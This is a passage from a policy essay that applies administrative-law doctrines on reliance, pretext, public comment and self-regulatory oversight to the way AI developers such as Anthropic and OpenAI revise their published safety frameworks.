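Australian judges refuse to go this far. In *Lam* (2003), the immigration department was considering whether to cancel a man's visa after a drug conviction. It told him it intended to contact the woman looking after his children, but never did. The High Court found that this hadn't deprived him of any chance to make his case, so the procedure was fair. Several of the judges also criticized the *Coughlan* approach, because they thought a judge who enforces the substance of a promise makes a policy choice that belongs to the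 government.

Canadian courts take a middle position, enforcing procedural expectations but not substantive ones. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada added that a decision is unreasonable if the decision-maker departs from longstanding practice or its own established decisions without explaining why in its reasons.

### Which approach suits a safety framework

None of these rules applies to a private company, which can ordinarily break a promise unless a contract or some other law prevents it. A drafter could still borrow parts of them, but the English test shows why borrowing them whole would be difficult.

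Most promises in a safety framework would fail at the first step. A company's promise to test its models every month is qualified if the document containing it also provides for its own revision. Anthropic calls its policy "a living document," so its readers can hardly claim that the company promised never to change it. An English court might conclude that they could expect Anthropic only to follow the current version.

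Readers have much better grounds to rely on promises about *how* a framework will change. Anthropic's promises about board approval and publication dates govern revisions, so a reader can rely on them even though the rest of the text may change. Enforcing them would not prevent a company from correcting a mistaken threshold. A drafter could therefore require a company to keep any promise about the revision process until the revision is complete. Otherwise, a company could remove its own notice period and loosen a safeguard on the same day.

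Substantive protection may also have a small place. Suppose a company persuades an outside laboratory to hire six people by promising it access to every new model for two years. This is close to *Coughlan* because the company made a definite promise to a particular organization, and keeping it would mostly cost money. However, the laboratory would be wise to get a contract, which would make the doctrine unnecessary.

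For everything else, the American duty to consider reliance seems about right. It lets a company correct a mistake that people relied on, which matters when the subject changes this fast. Its weakness is that a company can write "we considered the effects on all stakeholders" and do nothing more. The rule in *Paponette* helps with that. Once someone shows that the company made a clear commitment and that people acted on it, the company should have to produce evidence for its reasons, and lose the argument if it produces none.

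A company might give outside testers three weeks with each new model for two years without ever putting this in its framework. If it then gives them three days, it has not changed the text or broken a written promise. A duty to explain departures from established practice, like the one in *Vavilov*, would cover this change. But it would also give companies a reason to avoid establishing good practices, so a drafter should probably limit it to practices that the company has described publicly.

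### Who relies on a framework

Employees may have the strongest claim. Some will have turned down other offers, moved their families or accepted shares that they lose if they leave too soon. A company that advertises its safety commitments to recruits can easily foresee this. American contract law sometimes enforces a promise that somebody reasonably relied on, but an employee would have trouble using that rule if the company had made the promise to the general public and kept the right to change it. It is also hard to know how many people a commitment attracted. An employee who owns shares may gain financially from the weaker commitment she objects to, which complicates any claim for compensation even if her objection is sincere.

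A customer can often prove reliance with documents. For example, a bank's risk department might approve a model because its developer promised to monitor for misuse every day. The bank's file would show that it considered this promise, and changing to another model could take months. The bank's position resembles that of the dealers in *Encino*, although the bank can protect itself by putting the promise in its contract. A person who pays $20 a month for a chatbot can't negotiate a contract, but can usually cancel without losing much.

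Investors also have money at stake, but loosening a safety commitment will often make their shares more valuable, at least in the short term. Some will have invested because they thought a cautious company was less likely to cause a disaster and be sued for it. If the company misled them, securities law may already give them a remedy, so there is little reason for an explanation duty to give them another.

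Legislators may rely on frameworks more than anyone, but their reliance is harder to fit into the doctrine. A legislator might vote against strict rules because companies have promised to restrain themselves. California's legislature let large developers choose most of their own thresholds, which makes more sense if they choose reasonable ones. If developers later weaken those thresholds, the public is left with a worse bargain without a new vote. But nobody can prove why a legislature didn't pass a law, and a legislature that feels cheated can still pass one, so what it needs most is to learn of the change in time to act.

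Some rival developers may have spent heavily on safeguards because they expected the leading companies to do the same. *Demystifying Reliance Interests in Judicial Review of Regulatory Change* describes a similar problem in regulated industries. Companies pay for the equipment that a rule requires, and when the government reverses the rule, they don't get the benefits they expected. A rival developer could keep its safeguards and lose business, or drop them too. A drafter shouldn't let a rival use its reliance to stop a competitor from correcting a mistake, but should want the competitor's explanation to address whether other developers are likely to weaken their safeguards as well.

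The public has the weakest reliance claim, even though it has the most to lose. Most people have never heard of these frameworks, and few have done anything differently because of them. Someone who dies in a pandemic that a safeguard would have prevented hasn't relied on the safeguard in any sense a court would recognize. If a drafter counts everyone a model could harm as having relied on a commitment, every loosening will affect the same eight billion people, and companies will answer with the same paragraph each time. Danger to the public belongs in the main part of the explanation, where the company has to give its evidence about risk.

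A drafter could ask for something different for each group:

| Who relied | What the developer should have to do |
|---|---|
| Employees | Tell them before the change takes effect. Consider letting people who joined because of the old commitment leave without losing shares they have nearly earned. |
| Business customers | Ask the largest ones whether they use the commitment in their own safety reviews. Consider keeping it for them until their contracts end. |
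| Individual customers | Announce the change where they will see it, and let them cancel without a penalty. |
| Investors | Nothing beyond what securities law already requires. |
| Legislators and regulators | Notify them in advance, and list any testimony or public agreement in which the company cited the old commitment. |
| Outside testers and other partners | Keep specific promises made to them, or explain with evidence why that is impossible. |
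| Rival developers | Publish enough evidence for them to judge whether the same change would be safe for their own models. |
| The public | Address the added risk in the main explanation. |

A company can satisfy most of this in one paragraph if it asks people before it decides. Here is an invented example from a developer that wants to cut its outside testing of new models from 30 days to 10:

> Three customers told us they cite the 30-day test in their own safety reviews. Two can adjust by September. The third, a hospital group, needs until December, so we will keep the 30-day test until then for any new version of the model it uses. Our recruiting page has advertised the test since 2025, and 41 of the 260 employees who answered a survey said it had influenced their decision to join. We considered delaying the change for these employees but decided not to, because three times as many testers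 will now run the same experiments. We also cited the test in testimony to a state senate committee last year, and we sent the committee this notice a month ago.

The 41 employees don't get what they want, but they can see that the company counted them and why it overruled them. They can also dispute the reason, for example by pointing out that some experiments take longer than 10 days no matter how many people run them.

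Companies may respond to a duty to consider reliance by adding a sentence to their frameworks telling everyone not to rely on them. In *Regents*, the Supreme Court treated a similar disclaimer as one fact in judging how strong people's claims were, and a drafter should write the same rule into the duty. A company that tells recruits about its safety commitments but disclaims them elsewhere should still have to consider who relied on them.

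Tightening a framework can also disappoint people. A security researcher may have built her work around a model that answers detailed questions about software flaws, and a new filter could ruin months of that work. The developer should mention her in its brief explanation and, if it safely can, give her some warning or special access. If the developer has just discovered that criminals are using those answers to break into hospitals, it should install the filter first and notify her afterward.

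## Keeping the stated reasons honest

Even a detailed explanation can be dishonest. A company might make a decision and think of reasons only when critics complain. Or it might publish a respectable reason, called a pretext, to hide the one it acted on. As the DACA case showed, American courts ordinarily refuse to consider reasons devised after a decision (post hoc rationalizations). But they seldom reject a decision for pretext, because it is hard to prove and judges are reluctant to look for it.

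### The Chenery rule

Between 1937 and 1940 the Federal Water Service Corporation, which owned utilities in 13 states, submitted a series of reorganization plans to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Meanwhile its managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares for about $328,000. Under the last plan, they would have exchanged these for new stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The SEC found no fraud, but it approved the plan only after the company changed it to give the managers back what they had paid plus 4 percent interest.

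The SEC based this condition on court decisions about people in positions of trust. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), Justice Felix Frankfurter found that those decisions did not bar managers from buying their own company's shares. The SEC's lawyers had a better argument, that managers have too much control over a reorganization to trade safely during one. Frankfurter thought the SEC might have been entitled to rely on that argument, but because it hadn't done so, the Court would not uphold the order on that ground. A court can uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it made the decision.

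Frankfurter reasoned that Congress had entrusted this judgment to the SEC, so judges who upheld the order for a new reason would be making the SEC's decision for it. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out that the rule is unusual. Courts regularly uphold statutes for reasons Congress never stated, and an appeals court can affirm a lower court that gave the wrong reason for the right result. Someone reviewing an AI company's explanation might likewise accept any good reason, even one offered late, unless the drafter forbids it.

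Chenery doesn't stop an agency from trying again. By 1947 the SEC had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result," and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld its new order. Justice Hugo Black had more or less predicted this in his 1943 dissent, where he wrote that the Court could make the SEC "use more words" but doubted that they would make its purpose any clearer.

### Overton Park and the record

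A court also needs to know what evidence the agency had. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) concerned a plan to run Interstate 40 through a park in Memphis. Federal law allowed this only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. The transportation secretary approved the route without making formal findings. When a citizens' group sued, the lower courts relied on affidavits the government had prepared for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court rejected these as post hoc rationalizations and told the trial judge to review the full record the secretary had before him when he decided.

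The justices also explained when a judge may question officials about their thinking. If the officials made findings at the time, a challenger must first make "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior." If they made none, questioning them may be the only way to review the decision. An agency that writes down its reasons promptly can usually spare its officials from testifying. A drafter could offer the same protection to AI companies that promptly record their reasons.

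But the agency assembles the record itself, and judges usually trust it to do so honestly. *When Government Gets It Right* (Kranz, 2025) describes this trust as part of the "presumption of regularity," under which courts ordinarily assume that an agency is telling the truth about its process, record and reasons.

### The census citizenship question

In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask everyone whether they were citizens. The government had last asked every household that question in 1950. Ross wrote that he was acting on a request from the Justice Department. The department said it needed better data on where voting-age citizens lived so that it could enforce the Voting Rights Act's ban on diluting the voting power of minorities.

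The Census Bureau's experts predicted that the question would discourage some noncitizens from responding, and recommended using other agencies' records instead. Ross decided to use both the question and the records. States, cities and others sued because some states could lose federal money and seats in Congress from an undercount.

The record that the government first gave the court was consistent with Ross's account. It included the Justice Department's letter and the Census Bureau's analyses. Soon afterward, the government added a new memo in which Ross disclosed that he had begun considering the question in early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The challengers argued that the record must be incomplete. The trial judge agreed, and the two sides added more than 12,000 pages of internal documents. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New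 York* (2019) pieces together what had happened:

1. About a week after taking office, Ross began working to add the question. Nothing from that period suggests that he was thinking about the Voting Rights Act.
2. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his own job to "find the best rationale."
3. The director tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office in the Justice Department. Neither enforces the Voting Rights Act, and neither attempt worked.
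4. Ross contacted the attorney general himself. Only then did the Justice Department's civil rights division show any interest in the data.
5. Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the letter in which the Justice Department asked them for the question.
6. The Justice Department declined to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data.

Chief Justice Roberts wrote for two different majorities of five. With Justices Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, he held that Ross's choice was reasonable on the evidence. With the other four justices, he held that the Voting Rights Act reason, the only one Ross had given, "seems to have been contrived." Roberts wrote that the Court did not have to show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free," and that accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of requiring reasons.

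The Court sent the decision back without forbidding the citizenship question. But it ruled on June 27, 2019, and the government had said it needed to finalize the census form by the end of June. The administration gave up in July, and the 2020 census didn't include the question.

The Chenery rule alone would not have been enough to reject Ross's explanation, because he gave it when he made the decision. The challengers won because they obtained internal documents that courts rarely see.

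### How far the ruling reaches

Under Roberts's opinion, officials may take office with a policy in mind and then ask their lawyers to find support for it. A court may not reject a stated reason merely because the official also had unstated ones, including political ones. Ross lost because his only stated reason didn't explain his decision. He would probably have won if he had stated one reason that really mattered to him, even if he had left others unstated.

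Thomas, in dissent, thought even this narrow ruling would invite opponents of any major policy to allege bad faith and demand documents. He hoped it would prove "a ticket good for this day and this train only." *Pretext and Review of Executive Decisionmaking in the Citizenship Census Question Case* (2019), published on Justia's legal commentary site Verdict, also favors confining the ruling to its facts, though it agrees that an agency may not blatantly lie. Murray's *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law* (2020) goes further, arguing that a sufficiently reasonable justification should be enough even when it hides the real one.

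Murray's argument has some appeal for AI companies too. If a weaker safeguard works just as well, it may not matter that the company adopted it to beat a rival to market. But outsiders usually can't rerun the company's tests, so they depend on it to choose the right ones and report the results fairly. A company in a hurry to release a product has a reason not to do either.

The Supreme Court showed the ruling's limits in *Biden v. Texas* (2022), a case about ending the policy that made asylum seekers wait in Mexico. The administration had plainly wanted to end the policy from the start, but it spent six weeks reconsidering after its first attempt, and the Court accepted that as enough time for a genuine review.

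Since 2025, lower courts have become much more suspicious of the government. In September 2025, Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* listed more than 35 cases in which judges distrusted the government's information or representations. By March 2026 the count was 90, according to Just Security's *What the Presumption of Regularity's Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action*. Not all of these are findings of pretext, and officials supplied some of the evidence themselves by announcing their motives in public. The Education Department, for example, attributed mass layoffs to efficiency after officials had openly talked about shutting the department down. A company with careful lawyers is less likely to reveal its motives this way.

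Roberts repeated his line about naiveté in June 2026, when the Supreme Court stopped President Trump from firing Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026), she won because he hadn't given her enough notice or a chance to respond. So the Court didn't need to find that his stated reason was false. Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"* still reads the opinion as letting judges examine a president's motives, but acknowledges that the opinion may only require them to check that the stated cause is serious enough.

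### A case that turned on dates

Two months later a federal judge applied the census ruling in a case brought by an AI developer. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems.

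*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, concerned the department's designation of Anthropic. An official wrote the supporting risk assessment one business day after the order, and the designation followed two business days later. The judge noted that the government's supporting documents all dated from March 2 or 3 or from the lawsuit itself, except for a vendor's report that contained no evidence of the alleged risk. The department had worked with Anthropic for years without recording any such concern.

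The explanation also kept changing. On March 17 the official who had written the assessment warned that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during a military operation. A week later he mentioned only the risk from future updates. The day after the designation became final, he had emailed Anthropic to say they were "very close" to a deal. The judge considered the email but would have found the designation arbitrary without it. The dates and the changing explanation were enough, even without a confession.

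### Better decisions or better paperwork

Critics suspect that agencies mostly learn from these rules how to hide their real reasons. Nou, in *Census symposium*, wrote that Ross had "clumsily manufactured" his story, and a more skillful secretary could have avoided several of his mistakes, for instance by giving two reasons instead of one or keeping early discussions off email.

The best reply is that supporting a false reason takes work, and that work creates evidence. Ross needed another department to ask for the data, so his staff had to approach several offices, each time producing emails and potential witnesses. He also had to respond in writing to experts who disagreed with him. An official with a true reason has few of these problems. Having to write down a reason may also change the decision, if the official looks for supporting evidence and can't find any.

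This works only if someone can obtain the documents. Ross's first record would not have exposed him. An AI company can also produce supporting paperwork more easily, because its models can draft a persuasive technical report in minutes. But the company can't honestly report a test result from before the decision if nobody had run the test.

In the famous cases, agencies that had to explain a decision again sometimes repeated it and sometimes changed it. The SEC issued the same order again in *Chenery*, and the Biden administration ended the asylum policy a second time. After *State Farm*, the Department of Transportation adopted a new passive-restraint rule instead of repeating the withdrawal. The census question was dropped, but partly because time ran out. These cases are too few to show how often a remand changes the result.

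### Record-keeping terms for a developer

In a hypothetical case, a developer's framework requires outside testers to attack its safeguards for four weeks before the developer releases a powerful model. On May 4 a rival announces a launch. On May 6 the chief executive decides to cut the testing to one week, and on May 8 she asks the safety team to justify the cut. The team learns that outside testers found most past flaws in the first week. On May 20 the company publishes that finding as its reason, and the change takes effect.

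The finding may be true, and it may even be a good reason for the change. But it isn't why she made the change. A drafter could use five terms to make that harder to hide:

| Term | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The company fixes and dates its reasons before the change takes effect. | A better reason that the company invents in June, after complaints | The reason it published on May 20, which was on time |
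| It keeps its evidence and internal messages, and a reviewer can read them. | The May 8 request for a justification | A request the chief executive made in person |
| It records dissent. | A safety researcher's warning that the worst flaws took three weeks to find | A researcher who was afraid to object, or whom nobody asked |
| It discloses competitive motives. | The rival's launch, if the company answers honestly | A motive the company denies, if no document contradicts it |
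| It pays a penalty for misstating its reasons. | A signed denial that the launch mattered, if an email shows otherwise | A denial that nobody can disprove |

For the first term, the company should have to give both the date someone first proposed the change and the date of the final decision. Ross would have had to give the early 2017 date from the start. The company could deposit a copy of its reasons with an auditor on the day it decides, so that nobody can alter them later. After that, it could add a reason only by making a new decision, as in the DACA case. The same rule should cover new interpretations of existing text, since OpenAI published its narrower interpretation of its framework only when it released the model that benefited from it.

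The drafter should define the record broadly. If she copies the ordinary practice for agencies, the company will hand over its polished analysis and leave out the messages that explain why the company wrote it. The record should include drafts, relevant test results (including unfavorable ones) and messages about the change between the people who decided on it. The company should also have to turn off automatic deletion for those messages.

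A reviewer of a company needn't wait for a strong showing of bad faith before reading this material. Courts hold back partly to avoid intruding on another branch of government, a concern that doesn't apply to companies. Executives reasonably worry that the process could expose trade secrets or let rivals search their records for useful information. The drafter can address this by giving access to a confidential reviewer instead of the public.

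Recording dissent could make employees less candid, or tempt executives to consult only people who agree with them. It would help to specify by job title who must be consulted, such as the head of safety testing, and to require that person to sign an answer of "agree" or "disagree" with a short reason. The public could see the answer, but only the reviewer would see the name.

The competitive question needs to be specific, because any company can write that it operates in a competitive market. A better version would have the company state whether the old commitment would have delayed or restricted any product planned for release in the next six months, and whether anyone raised a rival's plans while discussing the change. American law doesn't require agencies to disclose their political motives in this way. But voters expect elected officials to have political motives, while a commercial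 motive makes people doubt a company's safety decision.

California already bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it's unclear whether the ban covers leaving out a motive. A drafter could settle this by requiring a senior executive to sign the company's account of its reasons and penalizing knowingly false accounts. Honest mistakes about the evidence should be excused, since test results can mislead anyone, but a company is much less likely to be honestly mistaken about why it made a decision two weeks earlier.

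The hardest case is a chief executive who never writes down her real reason. She might tell the head of safety over lunch that four weeks of testing is too long with a rival about to launch, and ask for a different justification. A reviewer could still interview both of them, with a penalty for lying. He could check whether, before May 4, anyone at the company had doubted the value of the last three weeks of testing. He could also check whether the company acts on its stated reason elsewhere, for example by cutting testing for models that face no competition. If both of them stick to the story and the company is consistent, he will probably never find out, and he will have to judge the change on the published reason alone.

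## Notice, public comment and the duty to respond

A reviewer who can't discover a company's real motive can still ask whether its published reason is right. Outsiders may know more about that than the reviewer does. A biologist might know that a virology test is out of date, or a customer might have seen a safeguard fail. But they can prevent a mistake only if they see the change before it takes effect. AI developers don't have to give the public that chance, as federal agencies usually do.

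### From proposal to final rule

An agency starts by publishing a proposal. Under the APA (as reproduced by the National Archives), the agency can give "a description of the subjects and issues involved" instead of the wording of the rule. Judges have demanded much more. According to *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce, 2012), they reject a proposal that doesn't identify every study and data source the agency relies on, or that doesn't adequately foreshadow the final rule. These demands make the comment period useful, since people can't check evidence they haven't seen or object to an idea the agency hasn't mentioned.

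The agency answers the significant comments when it publishes the final rule. These answers used to be very brief. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) quotes a 1959 National Park Service rule in which the agency said it had considered "all relevant matters presented," which left readers unable to tell whether anyone had presented any. In 1986 the Park Service wrote nearly 6,000 words about the comments on a rule for signs and structures in Lafayette Park in Washington.

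### Repeals and reinterpretations

An agency that had to seek public comment before adopting a safety standard must seek it again before repealing the standard. The Supreme Court made clear in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015) that this requirement applies only to rules that needed public comment in the first place.

The Labor Department wrote in 1999 and 2001 that mortgage-loan officers didn't qualify for an exemption from overtime pay. It reversed itself in 2006 and again in 2010, each time without inviting comment. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued over the 2010 reversal. Under an appeals court doctrine from 1997, an agency that had definitively interpreted one of its regulations had to give notice and invite comment before significantly changing that interpretation.

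All nine justices rejected the doctrine. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an agency must use the same procedure to amend or repeal a rule as it used to issue it. But Congress exempted interpretive rules, which tell the public how an agency reads a statute or regulation and don't have the force of law, from the public comment requirement. Because an agency can issue an interpretation without inviting comments, it can also change one without inviting them. Sotomayor wrote that requiring comment might be wise, but held that judges couldn't add the requirement. People can still challenge a new interpretation as arbitrary.

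If a drafter copied this reasoning for AI developers, nearly every change would be exempt from public comment. Developers didn't have to take comments when they adopted their frameworks, so a rule requiring the same procedure for changes wouldn't require comments either. OpenAI could also avoid comment by calling its narrow reading of its cybersecurity safeguards an interpretation. A drafter who wants comment in either case has to require it expressly. The justification would be that loosening a safeguard can endanger the public, whether or not the company consulted the public when adopting it.

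### An unanswered comment

In 2022 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to reject more than 20 states' plans for controlling ozone pollution that drifts into other states, and to impose one federal plan on 23 states instead. It chose pollution controls by estimating the point where further spending in upwind states would improve downwind air very little. Commenters warned that courts might overturn the rejections. They wrote that if some states dropped out of the federal plan, EPA would have to "conduct a new assessment," because the best controls for the remaining states might be different.

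EPA issued the final federal plan in 2023 and added a provision that the plan would continue to apply to whichever states remained. Courts kept suspending EPA's rejections of state plans until the federal plan no longer covered 12 of the 23 states. Those 12 accounted for more than 70 percent of the emissions that EPA had planned to address.

Several of the remaining states and affected industries asked the Supreme Court to suspend the federal plan while they challenged it, and they won by five votes to four in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). Justice Neil Gorsuch found that EPA had given no reasoned response to the commenters' concern. Its new provision showed that it knew about the problem, but "awareness is not itself an explanation." EPA had published a fuller explanation after the oral argument, but the Court didn't consider it because the Clean Air Act limits judges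 to the material available when the agency issued the rule.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, called the majority's theory "underdeveloped." She doubted that the commenters had clearly raised the objection and said EPA's method didn't appear to depend on how many states took part. She may have been right, but EPA's lawyer wouldn't say for certain that the agency would have chosen the same controls for fewer states.

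The Court didn't finally decide whether the plan was lawful, but EPA couldn't enforce it against the challengers in the meantime. An unanswered comment had delayed a pollution control. If a company loosened its safety framework without answering a comment about the change, the same remedy would keep the old safeguard in place until the company answered.

Suppose a critic warns that the model could become dangerous between tests now that the developer tests for cyberattack abilities quarterly instead of monthly. If the company replied only that it takes sudden improvements seriously and will remain vigilant, it would make EPA's mistake. It should explain how it would notice a sudden improvement between tests, or change its plan.

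### How long rulemaking takes

Many scholars of administrative law think rulemaking has become so slow and expensive that agencies avoid it. They call this "ossification," and most of them blame the courts above all. Yackee and Yackee tested the idea on 2,718 final rules that the Interior Department issued between 1950 and 1990. They compared the years before and after the end of 1975, when ossification had supposedly set in:

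| | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | Nearly 89% | Nearly 88% |
| Final within about 200 days of the proposal | About 80% | About 40% |
| Final within a year | About 90% | About 65% |
| Average length of a final Park Service rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

Rules took longer in the later period, but the department also issued more of them each year, and fewer than 1 percent took five years or more. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010), an earlier study of all active federal rule-writing agencies, found that procedural constraints might even speed rules up, although this effect might fade or reverse as a proposal got older. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about state governments from a survey of 1,460 agency leaders.

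Pierce objects that most rules are uncontroversial, and nobody disputes that agencies can issue those quickly. He thinks the problem lies in the hundred or so rules a year with the largest economic effects. He also points out that the Interior study measured time from the proposal, when much of the work was already done. In 90 EPA rulemakings that other researchers examined, the agency took an average of four years to write a proposal and another year and a half to finish the rule. Pierce applies that ratio to Interior and estimates that most of its rules took six to eight years from start to finish.

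That estimate seems too high. Interior finished about 65 percent of its later rules within a year of proposing them, so even on EPA's ratio most would have taken less than four years overall. But Pierce is probably right that important rules are slow. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, studied 16 rules in detail for a 2009 report and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that economically significant rules took two and a half years on average.

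A loosened safeguard against biological weapons would be more like one of these important rules than like a rule about park signs. However, a 60-day comment period is only about a ninth of the year and a half that EPA took after its proposals. Agencies spend much of the remaining time writing proposals and answers that can withstand a lawsuit. A drafter can therefore speed up the procedure without shortening the comment period, by limiting how many points a company must answer and how harshly a reviewer judges its answers.

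Pierce describes a much lighter procedure. In 1852 Congress created a board to write safety rules for steamboats, whose boilers often exploded. The board had to state reasons for its actions, but it didn't have to follow any other procedure, and courts couldn't review its decisions. Pierce credits the board with doing what was needed within five years. Unlike an AI developer setting its own safety commitments, though, the board was a public body and didn't sell the product it regulated.

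### Whose comments matter

It is hard to tell how often comments change a rule. Almost nine in ten proposals at the Interior Department became final, so comments seldom stopped one, but that figure doesn't show how much the department edited the proposals first. Judges also discourage large edits, because people can object that they never had a chance to comment on a final rule that differs too much from its proposal. Agencies therefore try to have a rule nearly finished before they propose it.

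*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes the comment period as a contest that favors "repeat players," organizations with the money and experience to take part repeatedly. These organizations attack the assumptions behind an agency's analysis, partly to prepare for a lawsuit. The agency's lawyers concentrate on detailed submissions from companies that are likely to sue, even if a campaign sends a million form letters. For example, a construction company that threatens to sue gets more attention than children with asthma whose air the rule would affect.

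Caputo argues that each generation added procedures to protect the public without removing the old ones, until government became both slower and harder to understand. EPA recently took three years to revise one number, its standard for fine particles in the air. It processed 700,000 comments and introduced the rule with a 200-page explanation. A drafter who adds a comment period, an audit, a board vote and a report to the legislature could easily make AI developers slower and harder to understand too.

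Experts may be less one-sided in AI. When a company loosens its safety framework, independent researchers and outside testers are among those with the most to say against it, and rivals may object too, for their own reasons. But few people outside the companies have seen the evidence, and some of those who have seen it depend on the companies for access or income.

Comments can lead a company to revise its policy even without a lawsuit. After Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, readers pointed out two passages that could be clearer. Anthropic rewrote both in the next version, 37 days later. If it had asked for comments first, it might have fixed the passages before the policy took effect.

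### Anthropic's five versions in 134 days

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Suppose it had published each one as a proposal on the day it actually took effect, and had adopted it unchanged on the day comments closed:

| Version | Main change | Took effect | With 30 days of comment | With 60 days of comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Complete rewrite | February 24 | March 26 | April 25 |
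| 3.1 | Mostly clarifications | April 2 | May 2 | June 1 |
| 3.2 | More power for the Trust | April 29 | May 29 | June 28 |
| 3.3 | New threshold for chemical and biological weapons | May 26 | June 25 | July 25 |
| 3.4 | Five changes, including who sees unredacted reports | July 8 | August 7 | September 6 |

These dates leave no time for answering comments, so the real delays would be longer. With 30-day periods, each change would start a month late and two pairs of comment periods would overlap by three days, which would be a nuisance but manageable. With 60-day periods, three proposals would have been open at once in the last week of May, and people commenting on version 3.3 would not have known whether 3.1 or 3.2 would be adopted.

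Anthropic could avoid the overlap by finishing one proposal before starting the next. With 60-day periods, version 3.4 would then have taken effect on December 21, more than five months after it was ready.

The dates in the 30-day column would also be California's deadlines for a justification, if these had been material changes to a framework covered by its law. A comment period would require the company to explain its rewrite on February 24 and wait until March 26 to act on it, whereas California lets a company act first and explain within 30 days. Anthropic did better than California requires by publishing its reasons the same day as the rewrite.

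Delaying some of these versions would have been harmful. A comment period on version 3.2, for example, would only have postponed the Trust's power to request outside reviews.

### Ways to make comment workable

If a rule required comment only on loosenings, version 3.2 could have taken effect at once. But a company might describe a loosening as a clarification. In version 3.1, for example, Anthropic explained that AI "doubling the rate of progress" meant doubling the overall improvement in AI, not doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic called this a clarification, and it may have been one. But researchers could become twice as productive without AI improving twice as fast, so the chosen meaning is probably harder to meet. The change would need comment if the rule counted narrower readings as loosenings.

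Companies may also weaken some commitments and strengthen others in the same update. In version 3.4, Anthropic reduced the number of employees entitled to see unredacted risk reports but also promised to tell the public when it redacts a report. A drafter should require companies to separate the two kinds of change, so that the new promise can take effect immediately while the public comments on the reduction.

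A fixed comment window of three weeks would probably be enough for most changes that weaken a commitment, if the company publishes its evidence on the first day. Anthropic's February rewrite could then have taken effect a few days after March 17, allowing time for the company to answer comments. But a short window favors organizations with full-time staff. A professor who is teaching may miss it, and a company could open it just before Christmas. A drafter could exclude major holidays, require the company to notify anyone who signs up, and let a regulator extend the window once for a complete rewrite.

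A short window also leaves little time to read the comments, especially now that anyone can use AI to write thousands that make the same point in different words. The company should have to answer each significant point once, however many people make it. It could use AI to sort the comments, as Caputo suggests agencies might. But because the company may prefer to overlook the best objection, it should publish all the comments, except for dangerous or confidential details, so that others can check for points it didn't answer.

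A company can't publish test results that show how to get past its biological-weapons filter. It could show them to a small closed panel of experts, who would publish their conclusions without the dangerous details. Anthropic already has a similar procedure for some of its risk reports. It asks outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company to comment publicly within 30 days.

The panel may fail if the company chooses friendly members, or if members soften their criticism to keep their access. Someone other than the company should therefore appoint at least some of them. Since version 3.4, Anthropic's policy has explicitly allowed different reviewers to see different sections of a report, as long as each section has at least one reviewer. At least one panel member should see the whole report, because otherwise every reviewer could approve their own part while nobody outside the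 company notices that two parts are inconsistent.

In an emergency, such as a required test leaking dangerous information, a company could suspend the test immediately and take comments the following week. Agencies have a "good cause" exception for urgent rules, but they have less reason to listen to comments once a rule is in force. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) advised agencies to do more to respond to public comments. An AI company would have even less reason to listen if the emergency change also saved it money.

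The best protection is to put an expiry date on emergency changes. A change could lapse after 45 days unless the company has taken comments, answered them and adopted the change again. The drafter should also define an emergency as a danger caused by keeping the old commitment. A rival's product launch wouldn't qualify, even if the company considers it urgent.

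## Who reviews the explanation: the SEC and self-regulatory organizations

A company that answers comments on its own proposal still decides whether its answers are good enough, but American stock exchanges usually can't make that decision themselves. Most are private, for-profit companies, and they write the rules for the firms that trade on them. But they have to explain every rule change to the SEC, the federal regulator of securities markets, which can block it. Exchanges are the best-known self-regulatory organizations (SROs), private bodies that make rules for their members under a public regulator's supervision. The clearinghouses that settle trades are also SROs.

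Like an AI developer, an exchange races its rivals to launch products, may earn more if it loosens a rule, and knows its own systems better than any outsider does. But an exchange's rules mostly bind other firms, which have lawyers and will complain about a change that hurts them, whereas a safety framework binds only the company that wrote it.

### What an exchange has to file

Congress created the procedure in section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, now part of the U.S. Code section *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*. An exchange must file "any proposed change in, addition to, or deletion from" its rules. It can't skip the explanation by deciding that a change isn't material, as a company might in California. Exchanges must also file new interpretations of existing rules with the SEC as rule changes. Under a similar duty, OpenAI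 would have had to file its narrow reading of its cybersecurity safeguards before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

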